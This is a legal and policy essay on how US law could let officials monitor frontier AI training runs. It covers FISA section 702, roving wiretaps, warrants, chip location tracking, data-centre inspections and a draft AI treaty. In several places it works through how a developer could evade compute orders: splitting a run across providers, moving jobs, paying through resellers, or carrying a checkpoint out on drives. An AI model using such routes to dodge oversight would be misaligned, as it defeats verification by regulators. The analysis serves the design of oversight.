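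The new wording matters most for colocation landlords. A landlord could previously say that it never handled its tenants' communications. Now access to the racks may be enough to bring it within the category, because the servers in them can almost certainly store or transmit messages. A company that runs one data centre for one developer would probably be covered too, because the category is not limited to companies that serve the public.

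Civil-liberties groups objected that the provision's wording reaches far beyond data centres. In May 2024 more than 20 organisations warned that the government might be able to "compel almost any US business to assist", since nearly every business provides some service and has access to equipment that stores messages. Their letter, quoted in *Wired* (2024), a post by the privacy group EPIC, urged the government to declassify the fact that the provision was meant for data centres. Goitein (2026), testifying to Congress, objected to the "dizzying range" of companies and organisations that might have to help.

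In response, the Justice Department promised senators that it would apply the new category only to the type of provider involved in the court dispute. The organisations thought it reckless to write a broad power and trust future administrations not to use all of it. Supporters also point out that the government may target only the same people as before. Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, stresses in a fact sheet that officials collect an American's information only when a foreign target communicates with or about that person.

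That is a reasonable answer to the concern about targeting, but it does not help a business that has to let officials use its equipment. The objection to the drafting seems right, because Congress could have defined data centres if it wanted to reach them. A compute law would be easier to defend if it described operators by the accelerators they rent out or house.

### What happened to section 702 in 2026

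The 2024 law was due to expire on 20 April 2026. Republican defections in the House defeated five-year and 18-month renewals that month, and Congress instead passed an extension to 30 April. KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) reports that a second extension, for 45 days, followed hours before that deadline. The House had also passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191, but it had added an unrelated ban on a government digital currency, which Senate leaders would not accept. The Senate voted 47 to 52 on 5 June against taking up the bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*

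On 11 June the House rejected another short extension of Section 702 by 218 votes to 198. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports that Democrats refused to support it while Bill Pulte, a housing official, was acting intelligence director. Section 702 was repealed automatically the next day.

Surveillance continued after the repeal because the intelligence court had approved a new certification on 17 March, and a transition clause keeps existing orders, authorisations and directives in effect until they expire. Companies remain protected from lawsuits for obeying them, and the court can still enforce them. It is less clear whether the clause covers an operator that received its first directive after the repeal. The government could argue that the surviving authorisation covers new directives, while the operator could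 reply that the clause preserves only directives already issued.

Before the lapse, some telecommunications carriers had indicated that they might stop taking part, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026). In November the new intelligence director, Jay Clayton, testified that collection had not fallen substantially, but he wanted a quick renewal so that companies would not start refusing.

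As of early December, Congress had not renewed the law. Some members wanted to add a renewal to the annual defence bill, while others insisted on a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' communications. Most of the debate was about those searches rather than which companies must help, although one Senate bill, S. 3893, would narrow the definition of a provider. If Congress does nothing before 17 March 2027, officials will generally need a separate court order for each target, and the court will be able to direct only the companies it specifies.

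### Bulk telephone records and the 2015 reform

Orders differ in how many companies they bind and how many people's information they collect. A pen-register order can bind many companies, including ones it does not name, but it concerns the communications of a particular target. Under section 215 of the PATRIOT Act, the government named a telephone company and demanded records about nearly everyone who used it.

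Before 2001, FISA let officials obtain business records from only four kinds of company: common carriers, hotels and similar places, storage facilities and vehicle-rental firms. Officials had to give specific facts suggesting that the records concerned a foreign power or its agent. Section 215 extended the power to "any tangible things" and lowered the standard, so that officials eventually needed only reasonable grounds to believe that the things were relevant to an investigation. From 2006 the government used it to collect domestic call records in bulk, including the numbers, dates, times and durations of calls. The intelligence court accepted that the whole collection was relevant because analysts needed it to find unknown contacts of suspected terrorists.

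The public learned of the programme in 2013 from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled in *ACLU v. Clapper* that section 215 had never authorised it. The judges did not think Congress meant "relevant" to cover everybody's records in case some proved useful later.

Congress replaced the programme that June with the USA FREEDOM Act. Officials now had to use a "specific selection term", which specifically identifies a person, account, address, personal device or similar item and limits collection as far as reasonably practicable. They could not demand everything from a named company or postcode.

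In terrorism cases, investigators could go one step beyond the first set of results. In Liu's example, an order for Alice's number produces her call to Bob and then Bob's call to Charles. Even under this narrower system, companies sent the National Security Agency data it was not authorised to receive, and in 2018 the agency announced that it was deleting three years of call records as a result. The expanded section 215 power lapsed with section 206 in March 2020.

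The selection-term rule would have allowed an order for the developer's records but not one for every customer's records at a named provider. It would also have made it harder to demand, as described earlier, that every large cloud provider list its customers above 6.9 million accelerator-hours, because that number describes a level of use and does not identify a person or account. The 2015 rule applied only to certain intelligence and communications powers, so it does not restrict section 705 of the Defense Production Act, but Congress might well include a similar limit in a new compute law.

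A less intrusive version of the two-step search could be adapted to compute. An order could start with the developer's account at the first provider, require disclosure of the bank details and parent company behind it, and then cover accounts at other providers that share those details. This could link the two halves of the split run without collecting every customer's usage. It could still miss a developer that paid through an unconnected reseller.

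### The clauses of a generic compute order

The table sets out what Congress would need to include in a statute for an order to follow one developer between operators. In its example, prosecutors apply for the order on day 40 and serve the third provider on day 52, two days after the developer moves there.

| Clause | Closest existing model | Effect in the split run |
|---|---|---|
| A specific target | 2015 selection-term rule | Covers the developer and companies it controls |
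| A defined class of operators | 2024 provider definition, made narrower | Covers anyone in the United States who rents out or houses more than 1,000 accelerators for the target |
| A finding that naming operators may not be enough | Section 206 | The developer left the second provider out of its declaration and could use others |
| A certificate for each unnamed operator | Pen-register law | The third provider can check that the order applies to it |
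| A list of the help required | Pen-register law's limit to routing information | Operators report accelerator types and hours, and keep any utilisation readings they already take |
| An end date | Pen-register law | The order lasts 60 days, from day 40 to day 100 |
| A report to the judge | Section 206 | Prosecutors report the third provider by day 62 |
| A right to object | Section 702 | The third provider can ask the court to cancel or narrow the order |
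| A transition clause | Section 702 | The order continues if the statute expires before day 100 |

With these clauses, the third provider would hand over its records from day 50 and continue reporting until day 100, which would add 19.2 million accelerator-hours to the total. Prosecutors could then show that the developer had used enough hardware to pass 10^26 FLOP, although they would still need utilisation readings to prove that it did. The developer would have to divide its 32,000 accelerators among at least 32 operators to keep all of them outside the order.

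Litigation over an operator's objection can outlast a training run. Yahoo's case took five months from the government's application to the first ruling, while the run takes just over three months. The statute should therefore require an operator that objects to preserve the relevant readings, but let it withhold them until the judge rules. That would protect the evidence without forcing the operator to disclose it under an order that might be unlawful.

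The order would also have to list different kinds of help for different operators. If the developer moved its own machines into a colocation building on day 50, the landlord could not report accelerator-hours, but it could provide its power readings and entry logs. An order that demanded the same figures from every operator would either be impossible for the landlord to obey or indirectly require it to install monitoring software on someone else's machines.

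None of these clauses helps prosecutors find the third provider. An order that binds "any operator served" has no effect on an operator they never serve. They would have to learn of the developer's move from network traffic, payment records, an informant or a regulator's survey. Congress could instead require every operator to check its customers against a confidential list of targets, as banks check theirs against sanctions lists, and report any match. But many people would then know about the investigation, and the developer might hear of it.

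Routine verification would require a different design, because an order limited to one target cannot account for all the computing at a site. Congress could adopt section 702's yearly approval, with a judge reviewing the reporting rules, how long officials keep the data and when they may search it. Operators could report each site's total accelerator-hours and identify only the customers above a high threshold. In the example, even with the move on day 50, all three providers would identify the developer at any threshold below 19.2 million accelerator-hours, while a customer renting a few dozen chips would be counted only in a site's total.

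## What changes when the computing moves?

An order that names a building stops producing evidence once the computing moves elsewhere, and a developer can move a training run in under an hour. Courts can write orders for records and wiretaps so that they still apply when a customer moves to another address, but permission to enter premises covers only a specific place. Congress is close to passing a law on tracking advanced chips, which would help when the hardware itself moves, though only outside the United States.

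### A job, a customer or a machine

A job moves when somebody restarts the same work in a different data centre. Training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model, and the run can continue from it elsewhere. For a model with a trillion parameters, the checkpoint might be about 14 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit connection can carry in roughly 20 minutes. Finding enough free accelerators at the new site usually takes longer. Suppose that, in the split training run, the first provider moves the developer's job on day 60 from its site in Texas to its site in Oregon, where electricity is cheaper. Readings ordered at the Texas address would no longer detect the job, but an order requiring the provider to log the developer's accelerator-hours would still work, because one billing system covers both sites.

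A customer moves when it takes its work to another operator, as the developer did when it left the second provider for a third on day 50. An order tied to the second provider's address now covers idle machines or somebody else's work, and only a generic order could apply to the third provider.

Hardware moves when an operator sells its accelerators or ships them to another site. An order tied to the old address then no longer covers them. If the order names the owner instead, it works until the owner sells the accelerators, and then someone has to find the buyer.

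### Why a warrant has to describe a place

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires a warrant to describe "particularly" the place officers will search and the things they will seize. Its drafters wanted to prevent general warrants, which had let British officials search wherever they liked. Under a test that Liu quotes, courts ask whether officers could find the right premises with reasonable effort and whether they might easily search the wrong ones by mistake.

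A street address satisfies that test for a data centre with one occupant. In a colocation building with dozens of tenants, prosecutors would be safer if they also described the developer's room or racks. But a cloud provider's software may assign the developer different machines from week to week, so a list of racks could be out of date before agents arrived. For stored data, prosecutors can instead describe the customer's account and have the provider find the files, as they routinely do with email.

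A subpoena for billing records must make clear which records the agency wants, but it doesn't have to identify where the accelerators were. Moving the computing therefore causes much less trouble for the first level of assistance, existing records, than for entry or equipment.

### How roving wiretaps follow a person

Title III, the federal wiretap law, normally requires prosecutors to describe the facility or place where they want to intercept communications. In 1986 Congress added roving orders, which let investigators follow a target from place to place. A district court explained in *United States v. Ferrara* that sophisticated criminals had begun to arrange their communications to thwart surveillance.

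The U.S. Code's *Procedure for interception of wire, oral, or electronic communications* sets different conditions for bugs, which pick up speech, and wiretaps, which take calls or data from a line. To monitor a training run, prosecutors would need to meet the wiretap conditions, because accelerators exchange data, not speech. For a wiretap, prosecutors must identify the target and show probable cause that the target's actions "could have the effect of thwarting interception from a specified facility". For a bug, they must identify the speaker and explain why they cannot practically specify the place, and agents may not start listening until they have established where the conversation will be. A senior Justice Department official must approve either application.

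Under that version, agents may intercept only while they can reasonably presume that the target is near the instrument that transmits the communication, a condition that suits telephones better than data centres. Title III counts a company as a person, so an AI developer can be the target. But it is unclear what it means for a company to be near accelerators it rents in another state. Prosecutors could argue that the developer is close enough whenever its account is using the machines. No court appears to have decided this.

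A provider that receives a roving wiretap order may ask the court to modify or quash the order on the ground that the provider cannot help "in a timely or reasonable fashion". The court must decide quickly. An operator might use this right if it had only a few days to arrange copies of the traffic from 16,000 accelerators. It could also cite *The Company v. United States*, which limits how far an order may disrupt a customer's service. The operator could make either argument regardless of why the developer moved its computing.

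After the wiretap ends, the judge must have the target notified within 90 days, unless prosecutors show good cause for a delay. The developer would eventually learn about the surveillance, but perhaps only after its training run had finished.

### *Petti* and *Bianco*

Defendants soon challenged roving orders under the Fourth Amendment. In *Memorandum Decision and Order re Constitutionality of 18 U.S.C. § 2518(11)*, they argued that the orders were "roving commissions to seize communications", much like general warrants, because the law let officers in the field decide where there was probable cause. The court replied that they had misread both the statute and the officer's role.

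The Ninth Circuit upheld roving wiretaps in *United States v. Petti* (1992). According to Liu, the judges relied on two limits in the law. Prosecutors had to identify the target, and they could get the order only if the target's conduct showed an intention to thwart surveillance. The court saw little danger that agents would search the wrong place, because they could tap only telephones the target used.

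A year later the Second Circuit upheld roving bugs in *United States v. Bianco*, a case about a recording of a Mafia induction ceremony. The rules for bugs had never required prosecutors to show that the target was evading surveillance, only that specifying the place in advance was impractical. *Bianco* is therefore the more useful precedent when a target has an innocent reason for moving.

### A developer that moves to save money

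When the Ninth Circuit decided *Petti*, Title III required prosecutors to show that the target was changing facilities to thwart interception. Congress weakened this requirement in 1998, and prosecutors now need to show only that the changes could have that effect. A developer that changes providers for a lower price can meet this test, much as it could have under the lapsed intelligence power in section 206. It is unclear whether the reasoning in *Petti* still supports the law, because Congress removed one of the two limits that the court relied on.

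A defence lawyer could argue that the missing limit, a requirement of evasion, was important. A suspect who changes telephones to avoid a wiretap can hardly complain that the order doesn't describe a place, because the suspect made that impossible. A developer who moves work to get cheaper electricity isn't evading anything. Cloud customers move work all the time, so without the requirement, roving orders could become the normal kind for any of them.

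The government replies that the developer's motive for moving does not change the risk of searching the wrong place. If the order covers only machines that the developer's account is using, agents are no more likely to search another customer's machines when the developer moved to save money than when it moved to hide. *Bianco* supports this view, which seems the better reading if the operator can reliably separate the developer's traffic from everyone else's. If it can't, agents would collect other people's data wherever the developer went, and the comparison with a telephone that one identified suspect is using would no longer hold.

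The developer still has a useful argument from the text, which requires that the *target's* actions be what could thwart the interception. When the first provider moves the job from Texas to Oregon to save on electricity, the provider has acted, and the developer may not know. Prosecutors also have less need for a roving order in that case, since they know which company to ask. The text fits much better when the developer leaves the second provider for a third, though a judge might want evidence that another move is likely.

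### Warrants and district boundaries

Under Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, a magistrate judge can ordinarily issue a search warrant only for property in the judge's own federal district, one of 94 in the country. A warrant from a judge in Texas would not let agents enter the provider's site in Oregon. They would need a second warrant from a judge there, which they can request by telephone and may get in less time than it takes to find the right building.

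Rule 41 has several exceptions. The table gives those most likely to matter for moving computing.

| Exception | What a judge may allow | Use in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Property that may move | A search in another district, if the property was in the judge's district when the warrant was issued | Covers a container of accelerators that a truck takes from Texas to Oklahoma |
| Tracking device | Following property across district boundaries for up to 45 days, renewable, after agents install the device in the district | Shows where the container goes but not what its machines compute |
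| Hidden location | Remote access to computers whose location somebody has concealed by technical means | Might apply if the developer hides where its job is running, but not if ordinary software moves the job |

The remaining exceptions concern terrorism, hacked computers spread over at least five districts, and places such as US territories and embassies.

Rule 41 treats information as property, so prosecutors could argue that the first exception in the table also covers a checkpoint that the provider copies from Texas to Oregon. They would still have to describe the new place. An ordinary warrant expires within 14 days, so it cannot cover a job for the rest of a 100-day run.

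District boundaries matter much less for records, because a court with jurisdiction over the suspected crime can use the stored-records law to order a provider anywhere in the United States to disclose them. Wiretaps fall in between. Title III lets a judge authorise interception only within the court's territory, except for a "mobile interception device". But since the Second Circuit's decision in *United States v. Rodriguez* (1992), appeals courts have treated a call as intercepted both where the telephone is and where agents first listen to it. Agents might therefore be able to use one order to cover several states, by sending copies of the developer's traffic to a monitoring room in the judge's district. That would be harder with a training cluster than with a telephone, because the cluster can produce far more data than an outside connection can carry.

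### Data centres on wheels and water

Manufacturers have sold data centres in shipping containers for years. In 2025, the American company Armada announced a container system of about one megawatt. Each container could power about 1,000 accelerators, so each half of the split run would need 16 containers. Nautilus Data Technologies opened a floating data centre on a barge in Stockton, California, in 2021, and the Japanese shipping company Mitsui O.S.K. Lines announced plans in 2025 to convert a ship into a larger one. Nobody appears to have trained a frontier model on such a platform.

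Police may search a vehicle without a warrant if they have probable cause to believe it contains evidence of a crime. The Supreme Court applied this exception to a motor home in *California v. Carney* (1985), after drug agents entered one parked in San Diego. The Court upheld the search by six votes to three because someone could have driven the motor home away before a judge issued a warrant, and because people expect less privacy in vehicles, which governments regulate heavily.

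The automobile exception would probably cover a container of accelerators on a lorry on a public road. A working container is different because it needs a large power supply, cooling and a fast network connection. In *Carney* the Court left open how it would treat a motor home used as a residence, but it listed relevant signs, such as whether the vehicle stood on blocks or had utility connections. Those signs were about residences, but a judge could use them to decide that a connected container was no longer readily mobile.

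The automobile exception might still apply to a container after its truck is removed. In *United States v. Navas* (2010), the Second Circuit applied it to a trailer that its driver had unhitched and left in a warehouse. Agents who entered a container under the exception could count the accelerators and write down their serial numbers, but they would be wise to get a warrant before reading any data on the accelerators. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court required a warrant to search the contents of an arrested person's phone, largely because phones hold so much private information.

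The vehicle exception lets officers search but doesn't require an operator to do anything. It also requires probable cause, so it could not support routine checks. The same limits apply on water, although in *United States v. Villamonte-Marquez* (1983) the Supreme Court let customs officers board a boat without suspicion to inspect its papers. Such papers could show who owned a floating data centre but not which models it was training.

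### Tracking the chips

US export controls still apply to a chip after it leaves the country, so a foreign operator can be liable for restricted chips in its tenants' servers even if it only houses the servers, according to Mondaq. An operator also breaks the law if it knowingly buys chips that someone exported without a required licence. Civil penalties can reach about $370,000 or twice the value of the violation, whichever is greater. Buyers therefore have good reason to check where second-hand accelerators came from, although nobody has to tell the US government each time a chip moves to a new rack.

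The Chip Security Act would give officials a better way to find diverted chips. In June, its House sponsor set out a detailed version in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026). It would give the Commerce Department one year to require security mechanisms for advanced data-centre chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The mechanisms would have to show reliably whether anyone had illegally diverted the chips to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo or another country that Commerce designates.

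Commerce could choose among location checks over a network, periodic inspections, regular confirmation by a trusted company that no chips are missing, and other methods. It could set different requirements for different regions and companies. Chip designers such as Nvidia would be the most obvious companies to build a technical mechanism. The duty would not fall on manufacturers that only make chips to others' designs. Commerce would define the exact categories of companies in its rules. The text would not direct Commerce to require new hardware for location checks, a remote off-switch or a mechanism that stops a chip from working outside an approved area.

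The Commerce Department could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and demand the information it needs from anyone involved in the chip's sale, distribution, "physical security" or "oversight". That wording could cover a colocation provider abroad, even one that never owned the chips. None of these requirements would apply to chips inside the United States.

Congress has given Commerce more choice of method over time. A draft published by the House Rules Committee (2025) required a mechanism "that permits location verification", but the June text would also accept an inspection. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a company could remove evidence before inspectors arrived. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, also wants the record of locations to be compulsory because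 it could help verify a future treaty. Both criticisms are sound for verification, because a treaty inspector would need a reliable count of all the chips, not just a warning when some had gone to China.

The bill has had strong support in Congress. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). The Senate then included it in its version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026), but the House's version had no comparable provisions (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, 2026). People familiar with the talks said that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval negotiators needed to include it in the final defence bill, and that the chip measures had changed very little (Eastland,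 *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the final text and Congress had not passed the defence bill. If it becomes law in mid-December with the June deadlines, Commerce will have to report to Congress by about July 2027 and issue a final rule by December 2027.

### What a location check can prove

In a typical network check, a trusted server sends a chip an unpredictable message. The chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, while the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes one millisecond, the reply must come from within 100 kilometres. Slow equipment can make the chip seem further away than it is, but not closer. The check fails if somebody extracts the key and answers from another machine.

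Location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimate cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That can distinguish Norway from China but not one Oslo data centre from another.

Nvidia has started introducing checks before any law requires them. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company said it would require non-US neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out accelerators) to use its free Fleet Intelligence software. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that a program on the operator's servers collects measurements and sends them to Nvidia. On newer chips, it can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware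 is genuine. Nvidia says the software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but it has not given a start date for the requirement or explained how it will check locations.

TecnoAndroid also points out that a chip's location does not show who is using its computing power. If the software's measurements include utilisation, Nvidia will have evidence of how heavily the chips are used, which a verifier could combine with an operator's customer records. The requirement is commercial, so an operator that refuses risks its relationship with Nvidia rather than a penalty for contempt.

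### Orders directed at a place, a customer or a chip

The table compares three ways of directing an order to monitor future computing. The chip column is hypothetical for US sites because the June text of the Chip Security Act excludes them.

| Event | Place | Customer | Chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| On day 50 the developer leaves the second provider for a third | Loses this half of the run | Continues if the order can bind the third provider | Stays with the second provider's chips and loses the developer |
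| On day 60 the first provider moves its half from Texas to Oregon | Loses this half of the run | Continues | Stays with the chips in Texas and loses the developer |
| A provider moves containers to another state, where the developer goes on using them | Ends when the containers leave | Continues | Continues |
| A provider sells its accelerators after the run | Finds an empty hall | Keeps the records of past use | Finds the new owner, if the tracking still works |

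If only the moves on days 50 and 60 take place, orders tied to the two original addresses would capture 42.2 million accelerator-hours, or 55% of the developer's total. At 40% utilisation, that is about 6.1 × 10^25 FLOP, well below the 10^26 threshold. An order tied to the original chips would capture the same amount of the developer's computing, but once the developer moved it would also collect other customers' activity, unless the operator recorded who was using each chip. An order directed at the developer could capture all 76.8 million accelerator-hours, but only if officials found the third provider and that provider recognised its customer.

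A record of who holds advanced chips, and where, could help officials find that provider. Relatively few companies have 16,000 advanced accelerators in one place, so officials could use the record to serve a customer-based order on each likely host. The Chip Security Act would allow Commerce to build such a record for exported chips. For sites in the United States, the government would need a separate source, such as a survey of large clusters under section 705 of the Defense Production Act.

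## When may inspectors enter a data centre or attach equipment to it?

Inspectors may enter an American data centre if the operator consents or a judge issues an administrative warrant. They can get a warrant without suspecting that anyone has broken the law, but they need a statute that authorises the inspection, and Congress appears to have passed none for compute. If inspectors leave equipment in the data centre, the Constitution may require the government to pay for the space it takes up.

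### Administrative warrants

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In June 1967, the Supreme Court held that cities could not punish two men for turning away inspectors who had no warrant. In *Camara v. Municipal Court*, a San Francisco tenant had refused to admit a housing inspector, and in *See v. City of Seattle*, a businessman had kept a fire inspector out of his locked warehouse. But the Court made such warrants easy to get, since a city only had to show that it had reasonable standards for choosing which buildings to inspect and that this building met them.

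In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same rule to federal safety inspections. In September 1975, an OSHA inspector asked to see the working areas of a plumbing and electrical business in Pocatello, Idaho. Nobody had complained about the firm, which had come up in the agency's selection process. Its president, Bill Barlow, refused to let the inspector in because he had no warrant. The Court sided with Barlow by five votes to three. Justice White wrote that without warrants, inspectors in the field would have almost unlimited freedom to decide whom to search and when. With a warrant, the owner knows that the inspection follows a neutral plan and what its limits are. OSHA could still make surprise inspections, because it could apply for a warrant without telling the firm.

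Justice Stevens, dissenting, thought that routine inspections were reasonable without a warrant and that the Constitution did not allow a warrant without probable cause. He had a point that the judge has little to check before issuing an administrative warrant. Such a warrant mainly protects an operator from officials who would choose its site out of malice or on a hunch.

If authorised by statute, a compute regulator could plan to visit every site with more than 10,000 accelerators, in random order. To inspect the first provider's site in the split training run, it would tell a judge that the site has 16,000 accelerators and is next in the order. It would not have to mention the developer. Its application should describe the plan, because in *Barlow's* OSHA had asserted that the visit was part of a programme without explaining the programme or why it covered the firm.

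A cloud provider can consent to an inspection of its own machines. A colocation landlord can let inspectors into the corridors and power rooms but generally not into a tenant's locked cage, just as a landlord can't let police into a tenant's flat. A warrant for a colocation building should therefore cover the tenant's space as well as the landlord's.

### The right to object first

Los Angeles required hotels to record each guest's name, address, vehicle and method of payment, keep the records for 90 days and show them to any police officer who asked. An officer could arrest a hotel owner who refused, and the penalty was up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The U.S. Supreme Court's *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel et al* (2015) struck down the duty to show the records, by five votes to four, because hotels had no opportunity to object to a neutral decision-maker before facing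 a penalty. The ruling did not affect the duty to keep the records, because the hotels had not challenged it.

A cloud provider's list of customers and the machines they rent is much like a hotel register. After *Patel*, a legislature can require providers to keep such a list, but a provider must have time to object before an inspector can threaten it with a fine for refusing to open the list. The Court did not think this would hamper police much, since most businesses consent and an officer can issue a simple subpoena to those that don't. An officer who reasonably suspects that a hotel will tamper with its register may guard it until the hearing on the hotel's objection. The equivalent for utilisation logs that software deletes every week would be an order to suspend the deletion while a judge considers the provider's objection.

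### Whether AI data centres are closely regulated

Inspectors may enter some businesses without a warrant because their industry is "closely regulated". In 1982, police officers inspected Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn under a state law that let them check vehicle dismantlers' records and stock during business hours. Burger had neither the licence nor the record book that the law required. The officers checked the identification numbers of several vehicles and parts and found that some were stolen. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the inspection by six votes to three in *New York v. Burger* (1987).

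The Court set three conditions for inspecting a closely regulated business without a warrant:

1. The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
2. Inspections without a warrant are necessary to make the regulation work.
3. The statute is an adequate substitute for a warrant, because it tells owners to expect regular inspections and limits their time, place and scope.

A government lawyer could make a respectable case for adding large AI data centres to the list, even though they are new. An industry does not need a long history of regulation to qualify. Stone quarries had no such history when the U.S. Supreme Court upheld warrantless mine-safety inspections of them in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981). The Court relied on how pervasive and regular federal regulation was. Car junkyards were also fairly new, but in *Burger* the Court treated them as a branch of the older second-hand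 trade. If Congress decided that training very large models was dangerous and licensed the sites that could do it, courts might treat those sites more like mines than like offices.

Operators have the better argument at present. In *Patel*, the U.S. Supreme Court said it had recognised only four industries in 45 years: liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards. It refused to add hotels because they are not intrinsically dangerous, even though criminals can use them. An operator could say the same of a hall of accelerators, which might be used for weather forecasting. Any danger comes from the model, which belongs to the developer. Los Angeles also pointed to its rules on hotel licences, taxes and hygiene, but the Court thought that if such general rules were enough, almost any business would qualify. It cited a brief from Google, one of the largest cloud providers, on that point. The existing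 duties to report a data centre's electricity use seem equally general. Little's *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required* reads the decision as restricting the exception.

A licensing law for very large clusters might overcome these objections, but the government would still have to show that getting warrants would defeat the law's purpose. That would be hard to show, because a judge can issue a warrant in secret before the first visit. A developer could stop a training job within minutes of learning that inspectors were outside, whether or not they had a warrant. Inspecting without warrants would save the government some paperwork but risk a court striking down the whole inspection programme. State inspectors might need warrants even if the federal Constitution doesn't require them. New York's highest court, for example, rejected this exception to the warrant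 requirement under the state's own constitution in *People v. Scott* (1992), five years after the US Supreme Court had approved it.

### Chemical and nuclear inspectors

Two federal statutes already open private American sites to international inspectors. The older one, the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*, carries out a treaty that bans chemical weapons and has an international secretariat inspect chemical plants, most of which make ordinary commercial products. Under the Act, the secretariat notifies the US government of an inspection, and the government notifies the company and sends its own officials with the inspectors.

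The U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* requires the government to ask first for the company's consent, which the company may withhold "for any reason or no reason". The next step depends on the kind of inspection. For a routine inspection, the government applies for an administrative warrant. It must show, among other things, that the treaty requires the site to report data, that the secretariat followed the agreed selection procedure and, for most kinds of site, that the site has had no more than one routine inspection that year. If the application covers every required item, the judge must issue the warrant promptly. For lower-risk chemicals, the secretariat selects sites at random, weighted by geography and by what it knows about each site.

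A challenge inspection is a visit that one member country requests because it suspects a violation at a particular site. If the company refuses consent, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. *Barlow's* may not have required a criminal warrant, since the Court said specific evidence of a violation could support an administrative one. But a visit prompted by an accusation closely resembles a criminal search, and Congress chose the safer standard.

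The statute protects secrets by limiting what inspectors may look at. Unless the treaty requires it, they may not examine financial, pricing, personnel, patent or research data, or sales data other than shipments. The company decides whether its own staff or the inspectors take a chemical sample, and no laboratory abroad may analyse it. A compute statute couldn't copy the list of excluded data unchanged, because an operator's sales records, which show the accelerator-hours each customer bought, are among the most useful evidence for a verifier. Congress would need to let inspectors see those records while excluding other data, such as model weights and training data.

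A company breaks the law if it wilfully refuses an inspection that the statute authorises. When Congress passed the law, it set a civil penalty of up to $25,000 for each day of refusal and a criminal penalty of up to a year in prison. At the assumed price of $2 per accelerator-hour, a site with 16,000 accelerators earns about $768,000 a day. A $25,000 fine would be about 3% of that, so the threat of prison would matter more. The statute also makes the US government liable for certain harm that the international inspectors cause. Data-centre operators would want similar protection in any law that let foreign inspectors near their customers' models.

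The other statute, from 2006, carries out the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wider access to look for undeclared nuclear activities. The government again asks for consent first and applies for an administrative warrant if the owner refuses. The Protocol sometimes entitles the IAEA to access on two hours' notice, which may be too little time to get a warrant. In those cases the statute lets officials enter without consent or a warrant, but only to the extent that the Fourth Amendment allows. Congress therefore left the courts to decide when such an entry is lawful. Wilful refusal can again lead to civil and criminal penalties.

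Both regimes allow the United States to protect its most sensitive sites. The president may refuse any chemical inspection if he determines that it may threaten national security, although the treaty gives countries no such right. The American version of the Additional Protocol excludes activities of direct national security significance. If an AI statute had a similar clause, a president could keep inspectors out of the data centres that other countries most wanted to see, and those countries could refuse American inspectors in turn.

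### Inspections in a draft AI treaty

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI, would have an international agency, the ISIA, carry out inspections. The draft is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two of the institute's leaders. Under Article X, the ISIA could inspect a suspected site based on "credible information about dangerous AI activities". The table compares these challenge inspections with those under the existing laws.

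| | Chemical, routine | Chemical, challenge | Nuclear | Draft AI treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The treaty's secretariat | Another member country | The IAEA | A member country or the agency's own analysts |
| If the US site owner refuses | Administrative warrant | Criminal warrant | Administrative warrant, or possibly none on two hours' notice | Depends on a future US statute |
| Limit on visits | 20 a year in the US for lower-risk sites | None in the US statute | No fixed number | 20 a year in each country |
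| Can the US refuse on security grounds? | Yes, under US law | Yes, under US law | Yes, for excluded activities | Article X gives no such right |

The AI inspections would be harder to start than challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but much faster once approved. A majority of the agency's Executive Council would have to vote for each AI inspection, whereas a chemical one goes ahead unless three-quarters of the equivalent council vote to stop it. The host country would have to open the site within 24 hours of the agency's call, while the Convention allows up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country.

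A treaty cannot override the Fourth Amendment, so Congress would have to pass a law that let American officials obtain warrants for the agency's inspectors. If Congress followed the chemical model, it would also have to make the prohibited training a crime, since a judge can't find probable cause for a violation that doesn't exist in US law. A day is enough time to get a warrant if the evidence is ready, but it may not be. The draft encourages tips from whistleblowers, including anonymous ones, and officials usually have to corroborate an anonymous tip before it amounts to probable cause. Countries may also be unwilling to show a judge the intelligence behind their request.

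During the 24 hours, officials could inspect people and vehicles leaving the site. This would be useful because a checkpoint of about 14 terabytes fits on a few drives, which an employee could carry out in a bag. But American chemical law generally excludes searches of people and their cars at the gate, so Congress would have to go further than it has before. Officials could more easily secure the building, because courts let police briefly hold premises to prevent the destruction of evidence while they apply for a warrant. The Supreme Court relied on those cases in *Patel* when it suggested guarding a hotel register.

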